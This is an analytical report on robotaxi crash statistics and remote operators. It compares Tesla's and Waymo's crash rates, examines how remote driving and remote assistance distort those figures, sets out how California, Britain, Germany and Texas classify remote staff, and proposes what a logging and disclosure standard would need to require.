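A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage or fleet size, and the agency warns that its published counts are not adjusted for either. Anyone who wants to calculate a rate has to get the mileage from the companies, most of which publish little or none.

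Remote help can distort safety statistics in three ways. Crashes that a remote driver caused may count against the software, and miles that a remote driver covered may count in its favour. A person may also step in before a failure becomes a crash, so the statistics leave out the failure.

### Tesla's 24 driverless crashes

Tesla is the best test of the first two problems because it lets remote staff drive and has reported the crashes that resulted. It began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. Motorhead counted 24 crashes of cars without a monitor in NHTSA's data up to September. These cars had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about two million miles) by the end of that month, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese article on Tesla's quarterly results.

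Remote operators were driving in three of the 24 crashes. One is the crash into a tree stump in Houston. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the other two, both from August. In Dallas, a car had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV, and the operator touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph while trying to move forward. In Austin, an operator steering a car down an alley between a dumpster and a utility pole hit the dumpster at about 1 mph. Neither car had passengers. This count excludes the fence and barricade crashes because a safety monitor was in the car.

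Dividing 24 crashes by two million miles gives 12 per million miles, or one every 83,000 miles. Without the three remotely driven crashes, the rate is 10.5 per million, or one every 95,000. Counting the remote operators' crashes against the software therefore raises its apparent crash rate by about a seventh. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty due to chance. If crashes happen independently and at a steady underlying rate, the 95% confidence interval is 7.7 to 17.9 per million with the remotely driven crashes and 6.5 to 16.1 without them.

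The corrected rate still counts every mile the operators drove as a mile driven by the software. Tesla doesn't publish the operators' mileage, so the shares in this table are hypothetical.

| Share of miles driven remotely | Remote miles | Crashes per million software miles | Crashes per million remote miles | 95% interval for the remote rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 10.5 | 1,500 | 310–4,400 |
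| 1% | 20,000 | 10.6 | 150 | 31–440 |
| 12.5% | 250,000 | 12.0 | 12 | 2.5–35 |

The top of each interval is about 14 times the bottom, because three events are compatible with an underlying average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The unknown share adds far more uncertainty, since the estimated rate for remote driving falls by a factor of 125 from the first row to the last.

If remote operators drove 12.5% of the miles, they and the software would crash equally often per mile. That share is hard to believe, because driving those 250,000 miles at Tesla's 10 mph limit would take 25,000 hours, which means more than four operators driving day and night since January. Even 1% seems high for a last resort, because it would mean one takeover every three miles if a typical takeover covers 50 metres. If the share is below about 2.7%, an exact test finds a statistically significant difference in crash rates,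 so remote driving probably has a higher crash rate per mile than the software.

The operators take over cars that are already stuck, sometimes with a few centimetres to spare, so their crashes don't show that they drive worse than the software would have in the same places. Crashes per takeover would be a fairer measure of their work, and should be compared with the results of leaving the car in place until someone arrived to move it.

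Remote driving makes the software look safer mainly because people take over on the stretches where it would do worst, so the difficulty of the remote miles matters more than their number. Taking 2,000 remote miles out of two million barely changes the software's crash rate. But if the software had driven those miles itself and crashed once every 200 miles, it would have had ten more crashes, and its rate would have been 15.5 per million miles instead of 10.5.

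A single crash rate also hides how quickly this fleet is changing. The Chinese article reports that driverless distance grew eightfold over the quarter. If that refers to the running total, the cars had covered about 250,000 miles by the end of June and had six crashes, or 24 per million miles. From July to September they had 18 crashes in about 1.75 million miles, or ten per million. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than mileage, but on these figures mileage grew faster than crashes, though six crashes are too few to establish a trend.

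Earlier estimates had other problems. In February, Fortune (2026) published Electrek's estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes and roughly 800,000 paid miles. Tesla was still redacting its crash narratives, so nobody outside the company and NHTSA could tell which crashes involved a remote driver. The estimate also counted all crashes but only paid miles, which makes the crash rate look too high. The fence crash, for example, happened in a car without passengers.

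Crash counts for the Cybercab, Tesla's newer two-seat robotaxi, include crashes from both service and testing. According to Webtekno's Turkish report *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of the Cybercab's first eight crashes happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver.

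### Failures that never become crashes

The 14 crashes in that February estimate happened while Tesla still had safety monitors in its cars. Electrek has argued that the monitors prevent "an untold number of crashes" and that the real gap between Tesla and Waymo could therefore be ten times the gap in the data. Electrek offers no evidence for that multiple and acknowledges that nobody outside Tesla knows the number. The reasoning is sound, since a person in the car can brake within about a second and prevent a likely collision, and nobody reports the near miss.

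Remote assistants take several seconds to answer, and the car has often stopped before it requests help. Without an answer, most of these cars would stay where they were. Remote assistance therefore probably keeps blocked lanes and stranded passengers out of the statistics much more often than collisions.

Waymo's record allows a rough check on this. Its cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in 50 million driverless miles through 2024, according to a study by the insurers' institute IIHS. At the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas, they would have had about 203. Remote help would have to have prevented about 139 crashes to account for the whole difference. If agents answered one request every 100 miles, one answer in 3,600 would have to have prevented a crash. At Cruise's old rate of one session every five miles, it would be one in 72,000.

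The second figure is too small to rule out by arithmetic alone. The better reason to doubt it is that a stopped car whose request for help goes unanswered doesn't usually hit anything.

Other vehicles may hit a car that has stopped to wait for a remote agent. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 28 happened while its car was stationary. Most of those cars were presumably waiting in ordinary traffic, and the data don't identify any that were waiting for an agent. Single other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars at a rate 40% below the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 65% below to 3% above. If more cars stopped in odd places for longer, collisions of this kind could well increase.

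Data on immobilised vehicles are scarce. A car that blocks a junction for an hour without touching anything does not appear in the federal crash data, and Tesla's reports include a stuck car only if it then hits something. The most detailed public count is Waymo's, of stops during the San Francisco power cut, but it covers only 11 hours of an exceptional day and gives no rate for ordinary days.

A crash rate also misses dangerous acts that end without contact. The school bus violation in Austin, for example, left Waymo's crash rate unchanged.

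### What the robotaxi safety studies count

Most of the evidence that robotaxis are safer than human drivers concerns Waymo, because it publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, published two comparisons in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023. The later paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types.

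Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies must report them. Waymo's researchers dealt with this partly by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, and partly by comparing only severe crashes, which people rarely fail to report. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections among the later study's main results.

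In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS read the narratives of Level 4 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They compared the crashes that met this test with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

The researchers had to discard most of the federal data. Merging duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They removed about 25% of these because a person was driving manually (107 incidents), the event was not on a public road (88) or it was not a crash (76); some incidents fell into more than one group. Two narratives were too incomplete to judge. Of the 736 crashes left, they judged 78% too minor for anyone to have reported. That left 159 crashes, of which 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of them driverless.

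Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, though nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, so fewer people could have been hurt.

| Study | Driverless miles | Main result against human drivers | Who may be helping in a "driverless" car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, earlier study | 7.1 million | 55% lower crash rate | Remote assistants, but no remote driver |
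| Kusano and colleagues, later study | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries | Anyone outside the driver's seat |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | 68% lower crash rate | Remote assistants and remote drivers |

All of these definitions put a car that a remote agent has just advised in the same category as one that nobody has helped. The differences between the definitions matter little for Waymo, because its remote staff do not drive the cars. The IIHS method could give wrong results for Tesla, because researchers might discard a remotely driven crash as manual driving or keep it as "driverless", and the remote miles would stay in the total either way.

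IIHS could not have done better with the federal data. In its sample, every crash coded as having no operator was Waymo's and every crash coded as having only a remote operator was Cruise's, although both companies used remote assistance. IIHS had already asked NHTSA for a separate code for remote driving. Teoh and colleagues also ask for monthly mileage by location, with supervised driving separated from driverless operation and remote supervision separated from supervision in the car.

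The decision about which crashes are too minor to count affects the result far more than any plausible correction for remote driving. If the researchers had kept all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. If they had kept only the 25 they were sure about, it would have been 88% below the human rate. The first comparison would be unfair because human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. The researchers included the doubtful cases, which works against Waymo, and their result agrees with studies that used other methods.

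The same filter would probably exclude all three of Tesla's driverless crashes under remote control, which happened at 0.4, 1 and 2 mph. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes another entry in the federal data, in which a car drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph and a rider later alleged that they had sought medical care. IIHS might not have considered that a crash.

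If 22% of Tesla's 24 crashes were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla had about five such crashes, or 2.5 per million miles, with an interval from 0.8 to 5.8. The true share may be higher, because the order has left out many of the most minor crashes since June 2025. Motorhead's title calls Tesla's robotaxis less safe than humans, but the human rate of about four per million miles lies within that interval, so the data don't show which is safer.

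Waymo has since published figures for longer distances. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Waymo* that the company's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports the company's claim of 92% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, and some safety advocates' objection that the data are incomplete. A forum post titled *Autonomous driving safety* quotes a later update, with an injury rate 82% lower over 220 million miles to March 2026. The growing distance makes chance a less likely explanation for Waymo's advantage, but it doesn't separate the software's contribution from that of the remote agents.

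### The safety of car and staff together

Waymo could reply that nobody needs to separate the software's contribution to safety from that of the remote staff. A cyclist passing a robotaxi faces the combined risk from the software, the remote staff and the company's procedures, and has no reason to care which of them prevents a collision. Airlines' accident rates also reflect the work of air traffic controllers, and passengers don't ask for a rate that excludes it.

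This argument is right about present risk. Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles already reflects any crashes its remote agents prevented and any their wrong answers caused. A person choosing between a Waymo and a human-driven taxi in Phoenix today needs that rate rather than one for unaided software, since no unaided service exists.

Accepting the argument also has a downside for the companies. If car and staff form one system, Tesla's relevant figure is 12 crashes per million miles, not 10.5, because the operator who hit the dumpster is as much a part of the system as the software. The record should also include cars blocking ambulances and passing school buses, because these incidents endanger road users even when nobody is hit.

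The argument fails when someone uses the combined record to predict safety after the combination changes. Waymo expects its mileage to grow faster than its remote staff. That may work if requests per mile keep falling, but past crash rates can't confirm it, because they come from past staffing levels. Suppose agents are busy 40% of the time. Doubling the fleet without hiring anyone or reducing requests would keep them busy 80% of the time, and they would answer somewhat more slowly. Tripling it would create more work than they could do, and the queue would grow for as long as the demand lasted, with no sign of this beforehand in the smaller fleet's record.

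Averages also hide the rare hours when remote help runs short. If a fleet drives 0.1% of its miles during those hours and crashes ten times as often per mile, its overall crash rate rises by less than 1%. A regulator watching the overall rate would probably not notice. An afternoon like the one in San Francisco would affect the crash rate even less, because it mainly caused stoppages.

Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places Waymo enters later, or to other companies. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above, but that figure is based on only two crashes, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Remote agents may also get more requests per mile on unfamiliar roads, which would add to their workload just as the company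 was expanding. Tesla's remotely driven crash in Houston happened about a month after it launched there, when it had only three active cars in the city, according to tracking data cited by Electrek. The crash suggests that a small new fleet can need remote help early, though a single crash is little evidence about remote driving in general.

The data could fall further behind as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the results encouraging evidence of safety "on a limited scale" but said the federal system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. By February 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving as far in 13 weeks as it had in the entire IIHS study. Reading every narrative by hand will soon be impractical.

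When the network fails, remote staff can't help, and safety depends on how well the cars cope on their own. The companies say their vehicles can come to a safe stop without a connection. If so, a network failure might cause few collisions, but it could still leave hundreds of cars stopped in the road when fire engines need to get through. A crash rate measured while the network was working can't be used to estimate how many cars would be stranded.

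## How the law classifies a machine with a remote operator

Courts and licensing offices usually have to consider a car and its remote staff separately, even though a crash rate can cover both as one system. They have to decide whether anyone was driving, whether that person needed a licence and who is liable for an injury. The answers can change within a single trip, because the same car may drive itself, wait for advice and then move under a remote operator's steering.

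### Whether a rescued car is still Level 4

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a fallen branch and gets past it only because a remote operator steers. There is a good argument that its driving system is still Level 4, because it drove the car, detected that it could not continue and stopped safely, which completed the fallback. On this view, the operator's steering is a separate stretch of manual driving at Level 0, just as it would be if a mechanic climbed in and took the wheel.

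The opposing argument is that stopping does not always achieve a minimal risk condition, which is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash. A car that halts on a railway crossing or in a fast lane is still in danger. If the company relies on a remote driver to get the car out of such places, that driver is finishing the fallback, and the system looks more like Level 3. If the car needs rescuing on every other trip, the company has probably overstated the conditions the car can handle.

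The first argument is stronger when the car has stopped somewhere tolerable, and the second is stronger when it hasn't. A count of rescues is therefore weak evidence of the level unless it also records where the cars were.

A car's automation level has legal consequences in California, where the rules adopted in April 2026 use SAE International's definitions. A January draft of the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* required companies to certify that a car was Level 4 or 5 before testing it without a driver. The adopted version allows the department to use "any relevant information", including news reports, to decide whether a car has a Level 3, 4 or 5 feature. This power will probably be more useful against a company that calls its car Level 2 to avoid the rules than against one that calls a Level 3 car Level 4.

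### California's remote drivers and remote assistants

California's rules divide remote staff into two jobs with very different entry requirements.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Performs part or all of the driving task or the fallback in real time | Gives the car information, advice or new goals, or alerts it that it needs to stop |
| Personal permit from the state | Required | Not required |
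| Driving licence | Valid, and held for the past three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No standard |
| Training | Certified for each type of driving task | Certified for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must explain how it will reduce the risk | No standard |

An earlier version of California's regulations would have required permits for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The California DMV dropped the permit for assistants because it accepted the argument that they do not perform the driving task. It added that permits would be a burden because assistants change jobs often. The permit was mainly meant to help the state check driving records, and a clean record would not have prevented the wrong answer in the Austin school bus case. Training and a clear prompt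 matter more for that kind of work. The department's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), mentions "permitting and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants", which readers could take to mean that assistants need permits too.

The rules don't say where remote assistants or remote drivers must work. Companies must record which jurisdiction issued an assistant's licence, but the licence need not be American, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines appear to qualify. An overseas remote driver would have more trouble qualifying, because remote drivers must be enrolled in a programme that notifies employers of changes to an employee's California driving record, and someone with only a foreign licence may not have such a record.

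The boundary between the jobs is less clear than the table suggests. California DMV aligned its definitions of both jobs with SAE International's at the industry's request, and SAE International's definitions conflict over whether classifying an object for a car counts as driving it. But the DMV's definition of a remote assistant covers people who give "information or advice", and the department explains that the car "retains continuous control" when they do, so it has in effect adopted the companies' reading.

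The rules also go beyond advice by requiring that an assistant be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its lane and keep it there. The January draft appears to change the wording from a "command" to reach a minimal risk condition to an alert that the system needs to reach one. This sounds more like advice, but an assistant who can stop a moving car still has considerable control over it.

For heavy trucks, the classification also affects working hours. Remote drivers must follow the same limits as drivers in the cab, including the federal maximum of 11 hours of driving in a shift for those hauling goods. Remote assistants have no such limit. Aurora's specialists, who work 12-hour shifts, would count as assistants if the company ran driverless trucks in California.

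### From testing to paid service

California requires a company to test with a driver in the seat, then without one, before it applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The law firm Covington calculates that a truck developer needs a million miles before driverless deployment, at least 200,000 of them in California. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's utilities commission, whose requirements did not change.

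Miles counted toward the threshold must be driven in autonomous mode, which the rules define as the ADS performing the driving task. Miles driven by a remote driver therefore shouldn't count, but miles the ADS drives on a remote assistant's advice do, so a company could meet the threshold even if its cars requested assistance at every junction.

Companies must give the department a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their cars are safe enough. For driverless cars, it must cover what triggers a request for remote help, how quickly staff respond, what they see, and the average and maximum latency. It does not have to include how often the cars receive help. Tesla and Aurora gave Senator Markey no latency figures, but they would have to give them to California to test there without a driver.

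Companies must also explain how they decide how many assistants to have available, an obvious question after the San Francisco power cut. The rules set no minimum, and companies give the explanation to the department rather than the public. The draft of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extended the requirements for remote staff from test cars to commercial fleets.

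### Traffic violations and the missing mode

Since July 1, 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The manufacturer must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The department can then ask for more information and, if it finds an unreasonable risk, restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit.

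The notice applies only to violations in autonomous mode. It would cover a car that passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, since the software was driving, but not a car that did the same under a remote driver's control. The officer could try to cite the remote driver personally, but would first have to learn that the car had one.

The rules define a second mode, conventional, in which a person in the driver's seat controls the car. A remotely driven car fits neither definition, because the ADS is not performing the driving task and nobody is in the seat. The January draft called for a cabin light to tell first responders whether the car was in autonomous mode, in conventional mode or remaining stationary, but it included no signal for remote driving.

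The gap also affects evidence. Companies must certify that a car stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in autonomous mode, and they must keep those data for three years. If a remote driver was steering, the requirement doesn't clearly apply, although a recording would be just as useful. The department can still ask for any data the company has.

### What replaced disengagement reports

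California's old disengagement reports were a poor record of remote help. The two reports that replace them improve on this by separating software failures from stranded cars, but neither measures how often remote staff help.

The first monthly report covers failures that prevent the automated driving system (ADS) from driving reliably. A company includes a failure only if it caused a test driver to take over, and a test driver must be physically in the driver's seat. If the same failure occurs in an empty car and a remote operator deals with it, the company leaves it out of this report.

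The second covers immobilised vehicles. A driverless car counts as immobilised if it stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven away by someone at the scene or by a remote driver. The company must state how long the car was stopped, whether remote assistance tried to move it, how it eventually moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

A car that starts moving again on a remote assistant's advice does not fit this definition. But the list of ways a car might have been moved includes "moved by command issued by the remote assistant", so companies may differ over whether to report such cases. If companies follow the definition, one that allows remote driving will report more immobilised cars than one that relies on advice, even if their cars get stuck equally often.

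The definition of an immobilisation could leave out most of the stops during the San Francisco power cut. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more but knew of only 64 cases in which its staff, a tow truck or a first responder had moved a car. If no other cars needed moving, about 4% of the stops would have counted as immobilisations.

An earlier draft of California's rules would have counted some remote interventions as disengagements. The text, which remains in the California DMV's January document but not in the adopted rules, covered cases where a remote driver answered a request to intervene in the driving. It also covered cases where a remote driver or assistant stepped in unasked, to drive or to bring the car to a safe stop. Routine advice would still not have been counted, but Tesla-style rescues would have appeared as a separate category.

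Crash reporting is stricter. Companies testing in California must give the state the full text of their federal crash reports, and must keep doing so under the June 2025 terms even if NHTSA rescinds its order. Reports of system failures and immobilised cars became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, which was August 26 if counted from their adoption on April 28. Both requirements therefore apply in December 2026.

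The rules may not last in their current form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a labour union, had promised to sue and leading state and federal politicians had promised to overturn the rules. It also notes that federal vehicle standards might override some of the design requirements, such as the light in the cabin.

### Britain's test of who is watching

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car therefore doesn't count as self-driving while a remote operator watches it continuously, ready to brake, even if the operator never touches a control. It can still count as self-driving if the operator only responds to queries from the car.

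This test is better than asking only who moves the wheels, because under it a company cannot call a car self-driving if the car needs constant human attention to avoid crashes. But it doesn't capture every kind of dependence. A car could request advice every few minutes and still pass, provided it was safe while waiting.

For a vehicle with no user in charge, meaning nobody on board has to be ready to drive, the Act creates the role of licensed operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. A separate company, usually the developer, is responsible for how the car drives. The Act also makes it an offence for either company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they require, so concealing remote help from an inspector could be a crime.

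The limits on marketing are less useful against hidden teleoperation. The Act lets ministers reserve terms such as "self-driving" for authorised vehicles, and prohibits marketing likely to mislead people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. A company could use the reserved terms for a robotaxi that met the legal test without mentioning the people who advise the vehicle remotely.

The Act does not license remote driving as such. In 2023, the Law Commission advised the government that existing law doesn't expressly require a driver to be inside the vehicle, but that other rules, such as the requirement for a proper view of the road, make it uncertain whether remote driving is legal. It recommended banning remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless there was a safety driver on board or the company had special permission. In the longer term, it recommended licensing the companies.

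Under the Commission's proposals, a remote driver would be responsible for bad driving, and the company would be responsible for a failed connection or faulty equipment. Victims would receive compensation without having to prove fault. The Commission also wanted to prohibit remote driving from abroad, mainly because British authorities would find it hard to investigate or prosecute someone in another country.

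The British government plans to introduce the full system of authorisation and licensing for self-driving vehicles in the second half of 2027. Under its timetable, small passenger services could start from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. In December 2026, British companies therefore depend mainly on those permits, trial arrangements and older road traffic law.

### Germany's two roles

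Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars requires a human "technical supervisor", who can switch off the automated system but does not have to watch the car continuously. If the car can't continue within its normal rules, it stops and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

The German supervisor does much the same job as an American remote assistant, but German law is more specific about the records. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must store data when the supervisor intervenes and when there is an accident or a near miss. The data include approvals of manoeuvres, commands sent to the car from outside, and the connection's latency and bandwidth. An investigator would need these records in a case like the one in Austin, although the law doesn't specifically require a recording of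 the supervisor's screen.

Since December 1, 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed remote driving on public roads for a five-year trial. It requires official approval and limits remote driving to approved areas. The remote driver is legally the driver of the vehicle, with the usual duties. A technical supervisor who started to steer would therefore be acting as a remote driver, and the driverless car's approval would not be enough for that.

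The same act can put the remote operator in a different category in each country.

| What the remote operator does | California | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches continuously, ready to brake | Suggests the car is not capable of driving unmonitored | Car is not travelling autonomously | More than a technical supervisor has to do |
| Approves a new path | Remote assistant | Works for the licensed operator, once the scheme starts | Technical supervisor |
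| Steers and brakes | Remote driver, with a permit | Driver | Driver under the 2025 ordinance |

### Texas and the owner of the system

Texas has done less to define remote work. A 2017 state law treats the owner of an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, whether or not anyone is inside. This suggests that the owner would receive the ticket for the Austin school bus violation, even though the agent in Michigan had answered a question, because the system was engaged.

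This law fits remote driving less well because it defines a "human operator" as someone in the vehicle, which excludes a Tesla employee steering from an office. If the ADS counts as disengaged during remote driving, its owner is no longer automatically the operator either. The state's general traffic code fills much of this gap by defining an operator as anyone who drives or physically controls a vehicle. A company could still argue that its software remained engaged, as Tesla's crash reports state, which would make the owner the operator even though an employee was steering.

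Texas passed a further law in 2025. Since May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run commercial vehicles without a human driver, and must confirm, among other things, that the vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. The state can suspend an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas now has more power than it had when Tesla's robotaxi service began, but the law does not create a permit for individual remote drivers like California's.

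### Pavement robots with a required human

Under British law, a car does not count as self-driving if a person watches it continuously. US state laws on delivery robots often take the opposite approach, and several states let a robot use the pavement only if a person controls or monitors it.

Virginia, which in 2017 became the first state to pass a law on delivery robots, treats the company or agent that controls or monitors the robot as its operator. Washington's 2019 law requires an operator to control or monitor the robot while it travels, but defines an operator as an employee or agent who is able to do so. Florida's definition covers robots that can work with or without active human control or monitoring. San Francisco's 2017 testing rules were much stricter and required a human operator within 30 feet.

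"Monitoring" can describe very different amounts of attention. It would certainly cover one person watching one robot, and perhaps one person responsible for 20 robots who looks only when an alert sounds. Starship's claim to operate without active human supervision would fit easily under Florida's definition. Under Washington's, the fit would depend on whether being ready to answer an alert counts as monitoring. Readers can therefore tell from these laws that a person has a role, but not how much that person does.

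This vagueness may be tolerable for a slow, light machine, but it would be a greater problem if a state applied the same wording to robots like Coco 2, which can also use roads.

### Federal bills

US states usually license drivers and make traffic rules, while the federal government regulates how vehicles are designed. Remote operation overlaps both areas. A person steering from an office looks like a driver for a state to license, but the screen, the network link and the software that checks the commands are parts of the vehicle's design.

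Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced on March 31, 2026 that he would soon introduce a bill to set national standards for remote staff's locations and qualifications, as well as for latency and reporting. The reporting rule could matter most, because the companies would not tell him how often their vehicles get remote help. A single latency limit would be harder to justify, since delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance.

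### Fifty metres by remote control

Suppose a driverless robotaxi with no passengers stops in a traffic lane beside some roadworks. Remote advice fails to get it moving, and after six minutes a remote driver in another country takes over. The driver drives it 50 metres at 5 mph, which takes about 22 seconds, before the car's mirror clips a cyclist, who breaks a wrist.

| | California | Britain | Germany |
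|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the driver? | The remote driver | Very probably the remote driver | The remote driver |
| Who is liable to the cyclist? | The driver if negligent, and usually the employer; perhaps the maker of faulty equipment | The driver if negligent, and usually the employer; motor insurance pays | The vehicle's keeper, without proof of fault; also the driver, unless they can show they were not at fault |
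| What must be reported? | A federal crash report within five days, with the full text to the state, and a monthly report of the immobilised car | The crash, to the police, if the driver does not stop and give the required details | Those involved must stop, help and identify themselves; the keeper must have the required records |

The driver's location abroad causes different problems in each place. In California, the company would have broken the rules if the driver had no remote driver permit, but the cyclist would still need to show that someone's negligence or a defective product caused the injury. In Britain, the Law Commission wanted to prohibit remote driving from abroad, and prosecutors might struggle to bring the driver to court. In Germany, the drive would be unlawful unless the authorities had approved the remote-driving operation, including the place where the driver was working.

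The company's liability is also less certain if the remote driver is a contractor, which California's rules allow, because companies are generally less liable for a contractor's negligence than for an employee's. The cyclist could argue that the company controlled the work closely enough to be responsible, or that it was itself negligent in hiring or training the driver. California requires companies to have at least $5 million available for claims from testing, so the cyclist is more likely to have trouble proving the claim than collecting damages.

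Under the 30-second rule, the federal crash report would record the ADS as engaged. California's report of the immobilised car would show that a remote driver had moved it, so someone with both reports could work out what happened.

Now suppose that the remote operator had drawn a path and the software had driven the same 50 metres. In California, the car would have been in autonomous mode with no individual driver, and the police could send the company a notice of noncompliance. The company probably wouldn't have to report the car as immobilised, because the car left under its own control. In Britain, if an authorised self-driving car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim without proof that any person was negligent. In Germany, the keeper would still be liable.

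A German cyclist could therefore claim compensation without knowing whether a person or software was steering. In California or Britain, the cyclist's lawyer would need to find that out early, and the company would have the log that records it.

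## What a disclosure standard would have to require

A disclosure standard would specify in advance what a company's logs must contain and who may read them. It would also have to address problems that rarely reach a court, such as success rates reported without mentioning human help and crash records in which an operator's steering looks like the software's.

No existing rule covers all of these problems, though several cover one or two. A full standard would have to require six things.

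| Requirement | Failure it should prevent | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| A time-stamped log of who or what moved the machine, with every prompt and reply | Investigators blame the wrong part of the system | Investigators in full; the regulator on request |
| Incident codes for monitoring, assistance and driving | A remotely driven crash looks like a software failure | The public |
| Regular help rates | A claim of autonomy leaves out the people behind it | The public, by city; the regulator, by type of situation |
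| Staffing, location and qualifications | A fleet outgrows its remote staff | The public, in total; the regulator, hour by hour; investigators, for individual operators |
| Labels on robot demonstrations | An operator's skill passes for the software's | The public, on the video or at the event |
| A statement of the human work in automated services | Customers or investors pay for automation that people perform | Customers and investors; the regulator can check the records |

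People injured in an incident should also get the part of the log that covers it, because in California or Britain their claim may depend on that record.

### A record of who or what moved the machine

The closest existing model is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it requires the automated driving system to log each request it sends to a remote operator and each input the operator sends back. Each entry must include the date, the position, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The manufacturer must protect the log against tampering and make sure it survives a crash.

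In a case like the Austin school bus violation, this log would show that the car requested help and that somebody replied. It might not include the wording of the question, because the regulation does not expressly require it.

| Event | What the EU rule records | What an investigator would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Control changes hands | The ADS switching on or off | The start and end of any remote driving |
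| The machine requests help | Time, place and reason | The exact prompt, the answers on offer and the machine's own plan |
| The operator replies | Time and place | The answer, the operator's ID and a recording of their screen |
| The machine uses the reply | Nothing specific | Whether it accepted, changed or rejected the advice |

The EU log omits remote driving because the regulation forbids the remote operator to drive. It allows a person to steer with a remote control only within ten metres of the vehicle, in direct sight of it and at no more than 6 km/h. The log also covers only periods when the automated driving system is active, so it could stop when a Tesla-style remote operator took over. A general standard would have to keep recording no matter who was in control.

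The EU rule's timestamps are also too imprecise. Each may be wrong by up to a second, so the measured gap between a request and a reply may be wrong by up to two seconds. A car at Tesla's 10 mph limit travels about nine metres in two seconds. Several companies already report their network latency in milliseconds, so accuracy to a hundredth of a second should be achievable.

The United Nations has written broader rules, which require vehicles to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) and manufacturers to monitor and report on performance (UN News, 2026). *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021) explains that the working group on data storage wanted enough information to establish the cause of any crash and the status of the system and driver. That aim assumes a single driver, which is not a safe assumption when a vehicle receives remote help.

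*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) compares the new system, the DSSAD, to an aircraft's black box. Chen and Hynd, working for the transport research company TRL, advised the British government on what it should record. A conventional crash recorder typically stores data only when an impact is severe enough to set off the air bags. It would probably have stored nothing when remotely driven Teslas hit the fence, the barricade and the tree stump, all at 9 mph or less. A DSSAD also records events that may not set off the air bags, such as a fallback or a collision with a cyclist.

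The *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the working groups, lists the events to record, including the system switching on or off, leaving the conditions it was built for, and performing a fallback. A collision also triggers a detailed recording of the vehicle's motion and sensor data. According to UNECE, the working group agreed on a proposal in 2026 under which this recording must include camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

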